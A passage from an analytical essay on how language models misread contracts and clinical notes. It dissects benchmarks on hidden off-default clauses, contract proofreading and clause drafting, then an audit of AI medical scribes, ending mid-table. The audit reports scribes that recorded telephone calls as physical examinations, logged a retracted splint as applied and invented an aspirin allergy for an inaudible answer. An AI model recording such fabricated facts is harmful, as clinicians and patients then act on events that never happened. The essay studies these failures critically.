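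Arbel and Hoffman then had a model label each hidden clause as matching or departing from the market or legal default. The six models were right about 93.6% of the default clauses and 59.8% of the off-default ones. These percentages, together with the overall score, fit a split of 97 default and 22 off-default clauses. All six models missed the same five contracts, and a model-assisted audit classed each of those five clauses as reversing a default. That makes it possible to reconstruct the results in more detail:

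| Type of hidden clause | Clauses | Predictions by six models | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 97 | 582 | 545 | 93.6% |
| Off-default, missed by all six models | 5 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Other off-default | 17 | 102 | 79 | 77.5% |
| All | 119 | 714 | 624 | 87.4% |

The 22 off-default clauses made up less than a fifth of the sample but produced 53 of the 90 errors. Five of them account for 30 of those errors. One of the five, in a licence agreement, let the licensee sublicense its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent, which the usual rule requires. The models did fairly well on the other 17, which is hard to explain if they only repeat standard terms, since a reader who always gave the default would get nearly all 22 wrong.

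### A reader who sometimes falls back on the default

A simple mixture model uses the two accuracy figures to estimate how often a reader follows the text. Suppose a reader follows the text with probability t and otherwise gives the default term. If following the text always led to the right answer, accuracy would be 100% on default clauses and t on off-default ones. Accuracy on off-default clauses would then put t at about 0.60, but the models scored 93.6% on default clauses, below the predicted 100%.

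The rest of a contract does not always reveal the hidden clause, so a more realistic version gives the reader who follows the text a probability q of reaching the right answer. On default clauses the reader can succeed by either route, and on off-default clauses only by following the text:

Default clauses: tq + (1 − t) = 0.936

Off-default clauses: tq = 0.598

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 1 − t = 0.338, so t is 0.66 and q is 0.90. By this estimate, the models answered from the text about two thirds of the time and from the default about one third. This is compatible with the earlier estimate, which credited two thirds of their success to general expectations, because both fractions can be high at once. The earlier fraction measures how often expectations alone would have been enough, while t measures how often the models follow the text when it conflicts with the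 default.

The model is too simple to support much confidence in t. It has two unknowns and was fitted to two figures, so it was bound to fit perfectly. It would fit just as well if we assumed that the 6.4% of errors on default clauses are slips that occur equally often on off-default clauses, which would make t 0.598/0.936, or 0.64.

A more serious problem is that t clearly varies between clauses. If each model independently had a 40% chance of missing any off-default clause, all six would miss a given clause about four times in a thousand. This should almost never happen in a set of 22 clauses, but it happened with five. Those five misled every model either because the rest of the contract contained few signs of the departure or because the default was unusually strong.

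The mixture also counts every correct answer on an off-default clause as evidence that the model read the text, but some of those answers may have come from the description of the dispute. A description written around an unusual clause may well hint that the clause is unusual. While preparing another test, Arbel and Hoffman found that models could name the winner of 76% of disputes from the description alone, where guessing would score 50%. Adding the contract raised this only to 82%.

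A language model labelled the clauses that departed from the default, and it probably learned what is normal from much the same documents as the six models under test. If it tended to label a clause unusual whenever the clause was hard for language models to predict, the labelling would account for part of the gap between 93.6% and 59.8%. Random labelling errors would instead make the gap look smaller than it is. Arbel and Hoffman describe the classification as suggestive and note that even experts might disagree about it.

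### The same mistakes from different models

The five shared failures matter to anyone who plans to check one model's work with another. On two of the five contracts, all six models chose the same wrong answer, and on the other three at least four of them did. Across all 119 contracts, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54, where 0 would mean that one model's errors did not help predict the other's. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a panel of models can replicate a reading but not independently verify it. They propose "choice of model" clauses, in which the parties name in advance the model whose reading of a gap will carry weight. A second opinion would be most valuable where terms are unconventional, but they warn that agreement among models should not be decisive there.

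Lawyers make correlated errors too, as the bottle dispute showed. But no people took the 119-contract test, so it can't show whether a lawyer would have caught the clauses that all six models missed. The researchers say models did better on unusual deals than any human group, but they are comparing about 60% for the models on one set of contracts with 55% to 59% for the human groups on another.

### The disputes that models found hard

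Arbel and Hoffman had models name the winner of a dispute to rule out the possibility that the models were merely good at multiple-choice questions. They took 145 newly filed agreements, hid one clause in each, and asked three models a yes-or-no question about which party should win. They then looked separately at the hard disputes, counting a dispute as hard for one model if the other two had mostly got it wrong without the contract. Supplying the contract raised accuracy on these disputes from 26% to 49%.

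The researchers regard the rise to 49% as evidence that the contract helped the models. It certainly affected the answers, but 49% on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss. Accuracy started well below 50% because the researchers had selected disputes whose descriptions pointed the models to the wrong party. Any long document that made a model less sure of its first impression could have moved the score towards 50%, even if it taught the model nothing about the hidden clause. The researchers could have tested this by supplying an unrelated contract.

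The analysis was also exploratory, done after the results were in. The researchers had planned to use two weaker models to identify hard disputes, and that method showed no reliable gain from supplying the contract. A different measure modestly supports their view. When the models had to write the missing provision, and GPT-5.6 graded the attempts, their success rate rose from 53% with the description alone to 61% with the contract.

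### Predicting a clause is different from reading it

In all of these experiments the important words were missing, so the models had to predict them, and even the best available prediction is sometimes wrong. For example, the carve-out in the altered indemnity between the Supplier and the Customer ends with "the Indemnifying Party's negligence". With the carve-out hidden, a good lawyer would predict the ordinary version, under which the Supplier does not pay for the Customer's negligence, and would be wrong about this contract without having misread it. The 59.8% may be close to the best anyone could do with 22 hidden off-default clauses, or far below it.

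A company that asks a model to review a contract normally supplies the clause, so it needs to know whether the model will still give the usual answer when the clause is unusual. The study shows that models have strong expectations about contracts, and that these sometimes override evidence from the surrounding text. It does not show that they override an explicit clause, which is much stronger evidence.

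*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) makes the most direct comparison between hidden and visible wording. In one example, a contract requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which it defines narrowly. A model answered a question about this duty incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. On a set of synthetic questions, supplying the definition raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 70% to 97%. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of the term from general knowledge, it scored only 71%. If the same holds for whole clauses, making the clauses visible would remove many of the errors on the 22 off-default clauses.

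*Task Matters* (2025) found that models performed worse when a passage contradicted what they had learned in training, even on tasks designed to be answered from the passage. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 percentage points on those tasks. The tasks did not involve contracts, but a model reviewing an unusual clause must also follow the text over what it has learned to expect. Models may have similar trouble with amended statutes. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that, on an earlier benchmark called LawShift, models relied on outdated legal concepts from their training data.

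Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave models rules whose exceptions had their own exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". The rules came from UK immigration requirements, an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and an invented construction insurance policy modelled on London market wording. The models could see all the relevant text. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft cases right. They ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times, each time rejecting an applicant who qualified under an exception.

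Nobody had seen the spacecraft law before, so a familiar default term can't explain those errors. The model had apparently applied the main rule and failed to work through the exceptions. Misreading an exception therefore doesn't always mean that a model has substituted the market standard. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four, but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

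By April the same model's error rate on the spacecraft cases had fallen to about 1.5%. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the insurance policy had risen from 96.6% to 100% with the same prompt, and neither model had a new version number. Simpson and colleagues see this as a risk for regulated businesses, since accuracy could also get worse without notice. They work for Aethis, a company whose rule-checking system competes with these models. Their results also show that a current model can apply a complicated visible exception correctly nearly every time.

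On ContractNLI, where the model also sees the wording, the 2021 BERT system did worse when a statement's usual answer was wrong, but that result does not distinguish misread clauses from disagreements with the answer key. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) puts altered clauses into contracts that the model can read in full. However, its labelling rules count a change as a "contradiction" only if it clearly breaks the law or removes core obligations, and they label doubtful cases "no". A licence that allows free sublicensing is unusual but lawful, so a model could do well under these rules and still miss the effect of such a licence.

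A better test would use the 22 clauses that depart from the default. Researchers could restore each clause to its contract and ask the same models the same questions, then repeat the test with the clause rewritten to match the default. A model that answered correctly both times would have relied on the clause's wording. If the models could see the five clauses that all six had missed and still gave the usual answers, that would be strong evidence of form-matching.

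## Defined terms, cross-references and missing provisions in contracts

A model given a clause may still get its effect wrong, because part of that effect usually comes from text elsewhere in the contract. ACC Docket's *Measuring and Managing Complexity in Contracts* compares a contract to a network whose nodes are sections, cross-references, defined terms and the uses of those terms. A change to one node can alter the effect of a clause twenty pages away, even if the wording of that clause stays the same.

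### How other clauses change what a clause does

Suppose the Supplier and the Customer agree that "each party shall keep the other's Confidential Information secret". The capital letters signal that the contract defines this term, so the reader must find the definition and read it in place of the term. The Supplier may pass on an unmarked customer list if the definition covers only documents marked "confidential", but not if it covers everything the Supplier learns on the Customer's premises.

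The reader also has to check whether another clause takes priority. In the indemnity, "Subject to Section 9" limited what the Supplier had to pay, but the amount of the limit appeared only in Section 9. Another clause may also determine how long a duty lasts. Duties generally end when a contract terminates, except those listed in a survival clause.

*COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the links between clauses into six types. One clause can complement another, define a term it uses, make an exception to it, set a condition for it, conflict with it or follow it in a sequence. Boilerplate can also affect other provisions without a cross-reference or a defined term, and *Modularity is not the Law* (2015) warns that lawyers are poorly prepared for this. For example, an integration clause makes the written contract the whole agreement. If the Supplier promised four-hour repairs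 by email before signing, the integration clause may cancel that promise, even though the section on repairs never mentions the clause.

A contract can also fail because it lacks a provision. *Better Call CLAUSE* cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which the contract had no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as missed profits). The resulting liability was $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract's fee.

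### A survival clause with the wrong number

In the Supplier's contract, Section 12 deals with confidentiality, and a clause near the end keeps Sections 9 and 12 alive after termination. Late in the negotiations, the Customer asks for an insurance requirement. The drafter inserts it as a new Section 12, and confidentiality becomes Section 13. The drafter corrects the reference in the liability cap, where the word "Confidentiality" stands next to the number, but overlooks the survival clause. The signed contract includes these provisions:

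> Section 9. Each party's total liability shall not exceed $200,000, except for breach of Section 13 (Confidentiality).
>
> Section 12. The Supplier shall maintain liability insurance of at least $1,000,000.
>
> Section 13. Each party shall keep the other's Confidential Information secret.
>
> Section 17. Sections 9 and 12 survive termination of this Agreement.

Each of these clauses looks ordinary. A year after the contract ends, the Supplier's technician leaks the Customer's files, which the definition covers, and the Customer loses $900,000. Section 17 lists the sections that outlast the contract, but it names Section 12, which is now about insurance, instead of Section 13, which created the duty of secrecy. As written, that duty ended with the contract, so the Customer has no claim for breach of it. If Section 17 read "9 and 13", the duty would have continued, the exception in Section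 9 would have lifted the cap, and the Supplier would owe the full $900,000. The error also means that the Supplier apparently has to keep buying insurance indefinitely.

A court might correct such an obvious slip, and the Customer might have claims outside the contract, but a reviewer should catch the error before anyone signs. A form-matching reader will probably report that confidentiality survives, because survival clauses usually cover it. The reader has to look up Section 12 to notice the error.

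For *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025), researchers planted similar faults in a 21-page contract for the sale of a company. One of the five inconsistencies meant that the contract could never lead to any compensation. Judging by their headings, the clauses were standard, each appearing in at least 75% of the sample contracts in the form books the researchers consulted. Their program, ContractCheck, can detect all five by testing whether the provisions are consistent with one another.

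### Proofreading a whole contract

Lawyers call the final check for such errors "scrubbing". To test whether models can do it, Bang, Fielding and colleagues (2026), in *ContractScrub*, built a benchmark with contracts prepared by experienced lawyers. The benchmark belongs to the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe it in more detail in *Thomson*, their report on a model that Thomson Reuters developed with Imperial College London.

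Nine lawyers, each with at least eight years in practice, took 44 commercial contracts from CUAD, recorded the defects already in them and planted others. A model receives a full contract and one category of problem, and must list every instance and where it occurs. One such defect is a reference to Section 9.1 that should be to Section 10.1, the same kind of error as in the survival clause. The right answer depends on the contract's own definitions and numbering, such as whether confidentiality is in Section 12 or Section 13, so knowing the usual terms helps a model little.

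However, much of the benchmark requires thoroughness more than comprehension. Of its 3,014 items, 1,505 are defined terms that the model only has to list. Another 689 are capitalised terms that the contract never defines, and 317 are defined terms written without capitals. A simple program could find many of these by comparing lists of words. The 130 incorrect references to a party are closer to the altered indemnity, since naming the wrong party can change who owes what. The other five categories, which include wrong cross-references, make up the remaining 373 items.

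According to the abstract of *ContractScrub* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, only one model exceeded 0.60 in average recall. In the version Bang and colleagues posted in August 2026, one model reached 0.75. The Thomson report, also from August, gives lower scores, so the two probably differ in their models or settings. The table compares the Thomson report's scores on ContractScrub with its scores on LegalBench and on a group of general tests of answering questions about long texts.

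| Model | ContractScrub | LegalBench | Long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 81.8 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 84.3 | 75.0 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 56.3 | 82.3 | 75.3 |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large | 55.4 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1 | 81.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.9 | 78.8 | 53.0 |

The seven models score within six points of one another on LegalBench but almost 25 points apart on ContractScrub. A law firm choosing between them by LegalBench score would learn very little about how well they proofread.

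ContractScrub's average gives equal weight to nine categories, one of which is the listing of defined terms. If GPT-5.4 listed every one of those terms, its average recall on the eight kinds of error would be:

(9 × 65.4 − 100) / 8 = 61.1%

If it overlooked some terms, the figure would be slightly higher. Either way, the best model in the table missed well over a third of the errors in a typical category. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

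Thomson Reuters made both the ContractScrub benchmark and one of the models tested on it. Its report describes the Thomson models' gains as spread across "multiple independently developed public evaluations", including ContractScrub, but the report's appendix labels ContractScrub as internal. Any advantage the company's model gained from this ownership was modest, because three competitors scored higher.

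The benchmark prioritizes recall because a lawyer can quickly dismiss a false flag, but a missed error stays in the contract. This is reasonable as long as there aren't too many false flags.

### When a model flags nearly everything

*Better Call CLAUSE*, from Arizona State University, used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce more than 7,500 altered versions of contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI, with an average of about three planted errors each. The errors fall into five kinds: ambiguity, omission, misused terminology, structural flaws such as broken cross-references, and inconsistency. Errors of each kind can conflict either with another part of the contract or with the law, which makes ten types.

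In the simplest test, the models answered yes or no to the question of whether a contract contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on F1. On the CUAD contracts it had a recall of about 92%, which looks excellent, but its precision and accuracy were both about 48%. The published figures imply that roughly half of the contracts were unaltered originals. With 100 altered contracts and 100 originals, the results would look like this:

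| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered contracts | 92 | 8 |
| 100 originals | 96 | 4 |

Precision: 92 / (92 + 96) = 49%

Accuracy: (92 + 4) / 200 = 48%

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly everything, so its answers were almost useless for telling whether a contract had been altered. A program that always answered "yes" would score higher on recall (100%), precision (50%), accuracy (50%) and F1 (0.67, against about 0.64 for Gemini).

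Some of the 96 flags could be correct, because the originals may already have contained errors. The lawyers who prepared ContractScrub recorded existing defects in contracts from the same collection. A bare "yes" also doesn't show which error, if any, the model detected.

GPT-4o-mini's results are stranger. Its accuracy on the CUAD contracts was only about 34%, and judging from its other scores, it appears to have flagged around four in five originals but only half of the altered versions. An altered contract is mostly identical to its original, so a model that failed to notice the errors should have flagged both about equally often. The way the test presented or scored the documents probably affected the results too.

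In a harder test, the models had to quote the faulty passage and explain what was wrong with it. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, typically gave the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only about 2 for completeness. When an error conflicted with the law, even the best model identified the right law less than 14% of the time. Form-matching would be expected to produce clear explanations with little substance, but one of the judges was also among the models tested.

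The answer key has weaknesses as well. Gemini wrote the errors, and a Gemini model also decided which were strong enough to keep. A legal expert confirmed that the categories of error were realistic, but three language-processing researchers, not lawyers, checked the examples. They reviewed a quarter of the dataset, judged 98.6% of those examples valid and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.98). Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed far less often when they relabelled ContractNLI. The researchers may have had an easier question, but a lawyer might also have rejected some changes that they accepted. The other two models tested were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All four were small or already old when the benchmark appeared, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

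A reviewer that correctly notices a tension between two clauses can still raise a false alarm. *ContraVis* (2026), a tool that shows users possible contradictions in a contract, had this problem when three people tried it. Its developers concluded that future versions should better separate genuine contradictions from exceptions and limits on scope. In the Supplier's contract, a $200,000 cap and unlimited liability for leaks might look contradictory, but the word "except" in Section 9 makes clear which one applies.

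### Clauses that leave out what matters

A model can also leave gaps when it drafts a clause itself. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four inexpensive models write 22 kinds of clause for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. The models were GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each prompt targeted one of 34 possible failures, such as a missing exception or the wrong jurisdiction.

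The clauses did well on formal drafting, fit with the scenario and internal coherence. They did worse on compliance with regulations and on risk allocation, meaning whether a clause divides possible losses in a commercially plausible and legally defensible way. GPT-5.4 Nano, the strongest of the four models, wrote a clause that capped the provider's liability at the fees paid but had no exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property. Qwen 3.5 Flash wrote in the style of a contract that "disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", but it didn't name a governing law or a place to bring a claim.

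Expressiveness, which covers clarity and precision, was also among the weaker scores, so the results do not divide neatly into good form and bad function. The good coherence score means less than it might seem to. Coherence includes whether a clause fits the contract's definitions and other provisions, but the models wrote each clause from a short prompt, with no full contract for it to conflict with.

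Language models did most of the scoring. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each rated every clause for severity on nine measures, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to cause litigation or be void). They then ranked one another's ratings anonymously, and the top-ranked rating became the official one. People reviewed only about 10% of the clauses, and Narayanan and Singh leave studies of inter-rater agreement to future work. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both drafted and judged clauses, but any bias towards its own did not help them much, since they received the largest share of high-risk ratings.

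A clause's overall rating was its worst score on any of the nine measures. Of 8,869 clauses, 23.9% were ready to use and 22.9% were at level 4 or 5. The rule makes sense, since a lawyer would also reject a well-written clause with one fatal defect, but it magnifies the judges' errors. If a judge wrongly gave a 4 on each measure 3% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of good clauses would be rated 4 overall (1 − 0.97⁹). The comparison between formal drafting and risk allocation is therefore more informative than the share of clauses rated high-risk.

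### Is the length of the contract to blame?

Scrubbing requires a model to keep track of hundreds of details in a long document. A model might overlook the wrong number in Section 17 through a lapse of attention, as tired lawyers do, yet correctly explain the error's effect when someone points it out. To test for this, researchers could give a model the survival clause twice, once in the full contract and once with only the few sections it affects. If the model caught the error only in the short version, the contract's length would be the likely reason it missed the error in the full one.

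The Thomson report contains some indirect evidence for this explanation. Thomson's developers first trained Qwen3.5-397B to change its values, for example to make it more politically neutral, which produced Snowdon. They then trained Snowdon further, with a focus on professional work such as law, to produce Thomson. The first stage raised the ContractScrub score from 40.9 to 55.4, while the second added less than a point. The first stage also raised the score on long texts from 53.0 to 74.6. In the smaller version of the model, it improved neither score. Better handling of long texts may therefore explain much of the large model's progress.

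Long-text scores do not explain the rest of the table. GPT-5.4 had the best ContractScrub score but did worse on long texts than most of the other models. The smaller Qwen model scored 73.8 on long texts, higher than GPT-5.4, and only 39.6 on ContractScrub. But finding the answer to a question in a long text is easier than finding every instance of an error, so a model could do well on the first task and still lose track of the text on the second.

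Models also fail on short texts. Singh and colleagues gave models selected clauses and a scenario, and asked whether the scenario complied with the clauses, breached them or fell outside their scope. Before special training, the models' accuracy ranged from 34% to 57%, compared with 36% for always choosing the most common answer. Length can't be the main reason for these low scores. However, GPT-4o wrote the scenarios to be misleading, for instance by giving a clear breach an innocent-sounding excuse, and another language model checked the answer key. The incomplete clauses in Narayanan and Singh's study also came from short prompts, but they may reflect gaps in legal knowledge rather than a failure to read.

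*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports a similar weakness in reviewing single clauses from Japanese government model contracts. Claude Opus raised 47.5% of the points on checklists drawn from published commentary on the contracts, and no open model raised more than 27%. Some of the missed points were about specialised matters, such as the consequences for a start-up that plans to list its shares, so a model could miss them despite understanding the clause. The developers also planted one-sided terms in 322 sound clauses as training material, but learning to spot these terms did not help the models with the checklists.

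## Clinical notes that record what did not happen

Lawyers can correct a bad clause before anyone signs the contract. A clinical note is a record of the past, so a later reader often cannot tell from the note alone that something it describes never happened. Clinicians increasingly rely on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to check and sign.

A scribe can record a false event in several ways. It may fill in a section of the template when nothing relevant happened, turn a tentative remark into a firm diagnosis, or record a plan as a completed act. It may also give a phrase its usual meaning when the phrase means something else in that note. Other false entries have simpler causes, such as a misheard word or a patient record that the scribe never received.

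### What a heading does to a sentence

A scribe typically transcribes speech, and a language model then sorts the content under template headings such as history, examination, assessment and plan. The meaning of each sentence depends partly on its heading. "Red rash on both arms" under history records what the patient reported, while the same words under examination record what a clinician saw. A model can therefore create a false finding by putting the patient's report under examination, even if it copies every word correctly.

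Headings also influence what a model writes. In most of the notes it has learned from, findings follow the heading "Examination", so it is most likely to write findings there, whether or not anyone examined the patient. In a note of a telephone call, the right entry would be "not examined" or nothing at all.

### Three scribes and 142 consultations

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. The study comes from Composo, a company that builds commercial tools for evaluating AI. The team did not use those tools in the measurement, but the company stands to gain if buyers conclude that scribes need more testing.

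The researchers ran 142 consultations through the products, which produced 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were mock consultations between UK clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated visits to US clinics, and 40 were scripts that the researchers wrote. Scribes B and C listened to recordings, while Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two versions of each note. No scribe had access to a patient record.

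Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared every one of those 5,898 with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements. 618 findings survived, and 177 of the notes (31.3%) contained at least one. Different searches often found the same error, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

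A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. Both also accepted all 13 candidates that the models had rejected and the researchers had mixed in. The models may have rejected real errors, or the clinicians may have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown. The headline rate depends on the standard of review, since the models flagged almost every note in a sample when given a more lenient instruction.

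The share of notes with a verified error also depended on the consultations. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings but 13.5% for a small group of scripts whose author did not know which errors the audit was looking for. The researchers had no human-written notes for the same consultations, so the audit can't show whether scribes are less accurate than clinicians. When Berdahl and colleagues shadowed emergency physicians, they could confirm only about half of the examinations in the physicians' notes.

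### Examinations over the telephone

The clearest errors come from telephone consultations. In ten cases the transcript shows that no examination took place, yet Scribe B or Scribe C wrote up examination findings as though a clinician had observed them. During one call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point and cannot, but Scribe C's note has a physical examination section describing the rash.

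These consultations produced 42 findings, or about 13 distinct errors. A model grading them against a written rubric rated all 42 critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. Fox and colleagues describe the errors as history rewritten as examination, so at least some of the content, possibly including the rash, came from the conversation and ended up under the wrong heading. A doctor who later reads about a rash under the examination heading will assume a colleague has looked at the skin.

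This is the error we would expect from a writer that matches form, because the note looks complete and each sentence in it is ordinary. But the audit did not test whether the heading caused it. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same transcript with and without an examination heading in the template. The audit also does not show how often the error occurs, because nobody recorded which of the other consultations were remote. The error is avoidable, since Scribe A produced none of the 42 findings.

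### Plans and second thoughts

In one of the US consultations, the clinician proposes a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately takes it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note reads "Thumb spica applied". The transcript it worked from contained the retraction, so mishearing cannot explain the error. The note uses the right vocabulary for an injured wrist and ends the way a treatment plan normally does, but it ignores the "not" and so records the wrong treatment.

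Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the categories they had taken from earlier studies of scribes, so they added a new one. The new category rests on very little evidence, because all 11 findings in it come from that single consultation, in notes by Scribes A and B, and amount to about two distinct errors.

Plans recorded as completed acts were more common, with 46 findings across all three products. In one consultation, the clinician still had to arrange an electrocardiogram (ECG) with reception, but Scribe C recorded it as performed that day. In another, the clinician discussed a choice between two antibiotics, but Scribe C listed both as issued prescriptions. Under the rubric, 44 of the 46 findings were critical. The true number of such errors is probably higher, because the reviewing models upheld only 4.5% of the candidates from the search for this type of error, the lowest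 share of any type.

The reviewers may have missed genuine errors among the candidates they rejected. In one case, a patient's rash faded under pressure, but a scribe recorded a teaching point about rashes that do not fade, which can be a sign of meningitis, as though the clinician had seen one. The models did not count this as an error, but the independent clinician judged it genuine and critical.

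The researchers sorted their findings into 17 groups, but none is specifically for possible diagnoses recorded as definite. This error occurred in a study in which models rewrote existing hospital notes. A scan had shown a spot that was probably a recent stroke, but the rewritten note said an MRI had "confirmed" it.

### Words that mean something else in this note

Some phrases can't be read correctly without knowing why the clinician wrote them. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who writes that the return of a cancer is unlikely. The clinician mentions it only because the patient keeps asking, and wants colleagues to know the answer. Because doctors often list a diagnosis they are considering, a model could easily take the entry as a sign that somebody suspects the cancer is back.

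That example is hypothetical, but *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) found real misreadings. In the study, three small language models paraphrased millions of notes from a US hospital database. Paraphrasing is a useful test because there is no recording to mishear and the original note contains everything the model needs to say.

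One model's paraphrase stated that surgery took place on the day of discharge, because the model had misunderstood a part of the note called "Surgery Discharge". Another paraphrase described a patient as having no symptoms from low blood sugar, as he had said himself, but the rest of the note showed that he did have symptoms. A third stated that a patient's anaemia had been treated with iron, when the note mentioned only a test of how well the patient's blood could bind iron. Iron is a common treatment for anaemia, so this error resembles that of a contract reader who fills in the default term.

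Some misreadings replaced the unusual with the usual, but one paraphrase did the reverse and gave a patient's breathing rate as 142 per minute, which is impossible for an adult. The 142 was a blood pressure reading, and the paraphrase then used the true breathing rate, 18, as part of the blood pressure. The model had apparently mixed up the numbers in a row. A model that relied more on what such notes usually say would have avoided this mistake.

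One researcher, with a background in medical informatics, sorted the errors and counted misreadings of context as the most common type. No panel of clinicians checked the labels, and at least one looks doubtful. The statement that a patient's vital signs were stable was labeled wrong because the white blood cell count was high, but that count is not a vital sign.

The models, all released in 2024 or earlier, were also right most of the time. In a sample of 25 notes, Gemini 2.5 judged that the original note supported 90% of the statements in the paraphrases by Llama 3.1 8B and 97% of those by Mistral 7B. On the five longest notes, the researchers also gave the models about 150 words at a time. Llama's paraphrases then kept 79% of the original facts instead of 31%, but the share of supported statements fell from 90% to 87%. Shorter passages helped the model keep details but left out other parts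 of the note that it needed to interpret them.

### What bad audio and missing records can explain

The scribes in the audit had neither the original note nor a patient record, so their errors have more possible causes. The table lists the largest groups of findings and the smaller ones described above.

| Error in the scribe's note | Findings | Consultations | Could poor audio or a missing record be the cause? |
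|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | In some cases |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | Yes, in part |
| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | No, all from Scribe A's transcripts |
| "Yesterday" and similar words turned into a date | 44 | 17 | Yes, in part |
| Telephone history recorded as an examination | 42 | 10 | No |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | Unlikely |
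| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | Unlikely |
| Retracted splint recorded as applied | 11 | 1 | Not for Scribe A |

Some medication errors look like mishearing. Scribe C replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The omitted diagnoses may have more to do with design than with reading. Both of Scribe A's note formats left them out and neither of the other products did, which suggests that Scribe A's formats had no obvious place for a diagnosis. If so, leaving out a heading can cause omissions, in addition to the inventions that empty headings can prompt.

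A scribe connected to a patient record would normally know the patient's name and sex, and any scribe in real use would know the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a verified error from 31.3% to 24.8%. The rate for connected scribes could be higher or lower than 24.8%, because a record might fail to prevent some of the excluded errors or might prevent others too.

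Missing information doesn't explain why a scribe writes down an answer instead of leaving a gap. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's reply to a question about allergies was also inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that entry might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. A careful human note-taker would have written "inaudible" in both places.

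The telephone examinations and the retracted splint are therefore the audit's best evidence of misreading. The conversation contained the necessary information, and no patient record could have contradicted it.

### Finding errors in existing notes

Models can also check notes that someone else wrote. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with planted errors of ten types, including wrong diagnoses, wrong drugs and misinterpreted laboratory values. The cases are in English, Chinese and Arabic, and two clinicians reviewed every one. A model must decide whether a case contains an error, find the faulty sentence and correct it.

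The best model in English, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5, judged 77.9% of the cases correctly and also located the error in 77.4%. GPT-4o scored 59.6% and 34.6%, so it apparently based many of its correct verdicts on the wrong sentence. The best detection scores in Chinese and Arabic were 75.0% and 71.1%. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

The benchmark measures medical knowledge at least as much as reading. Ma and colleagues made most of the English and Chinese cases from medical examination questions, writing the right answer into one version of each case and a wrong answer into another. In one example, the error is treating an HbA1c of 5.2%, a normal result on a test of long-term blood sugar, as proof of diabetes. A model could interpret that sentence correctly and still miss the error because it hadn't learned the threshold.

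Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, compared nine models with two physicians on an earlier test called MEDEC. Its test set has 925 texts from examination questions and real hospital notes, and 475 of them contain one planted error. The physicians' answers came from the paper that introduced MEDEC and covered only part of the test set. The physicians found the task hard too, and agreed only 69% of the time on whether a text contained an error.

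Ahmed and colleagues concluded from the models' answers that models recognise standard patterns, such as a well-known scan result paired with the wrong diagnosis. The models more often missed causal inconsistencies spread over several sentences. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini overlooked a treatment recommendation that conflicted with measurements of the patient's circulation earlier in the note. According to the paper, physicians consistently caught such problems.

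The published figures support this for some models but not for GPT-5. Of the error types, Ahmed and colleagues link management errors, meaning errors in decisions about a patient's care, most closely to reasoning across sentences. The table shows how often each reviewer located the faulty sentence. The models had seen ten similar solved cases before each answer.

| Reviewer | Diagnosis errors located | Management errors located | Correct texts wrongly flagged |
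|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 48% |
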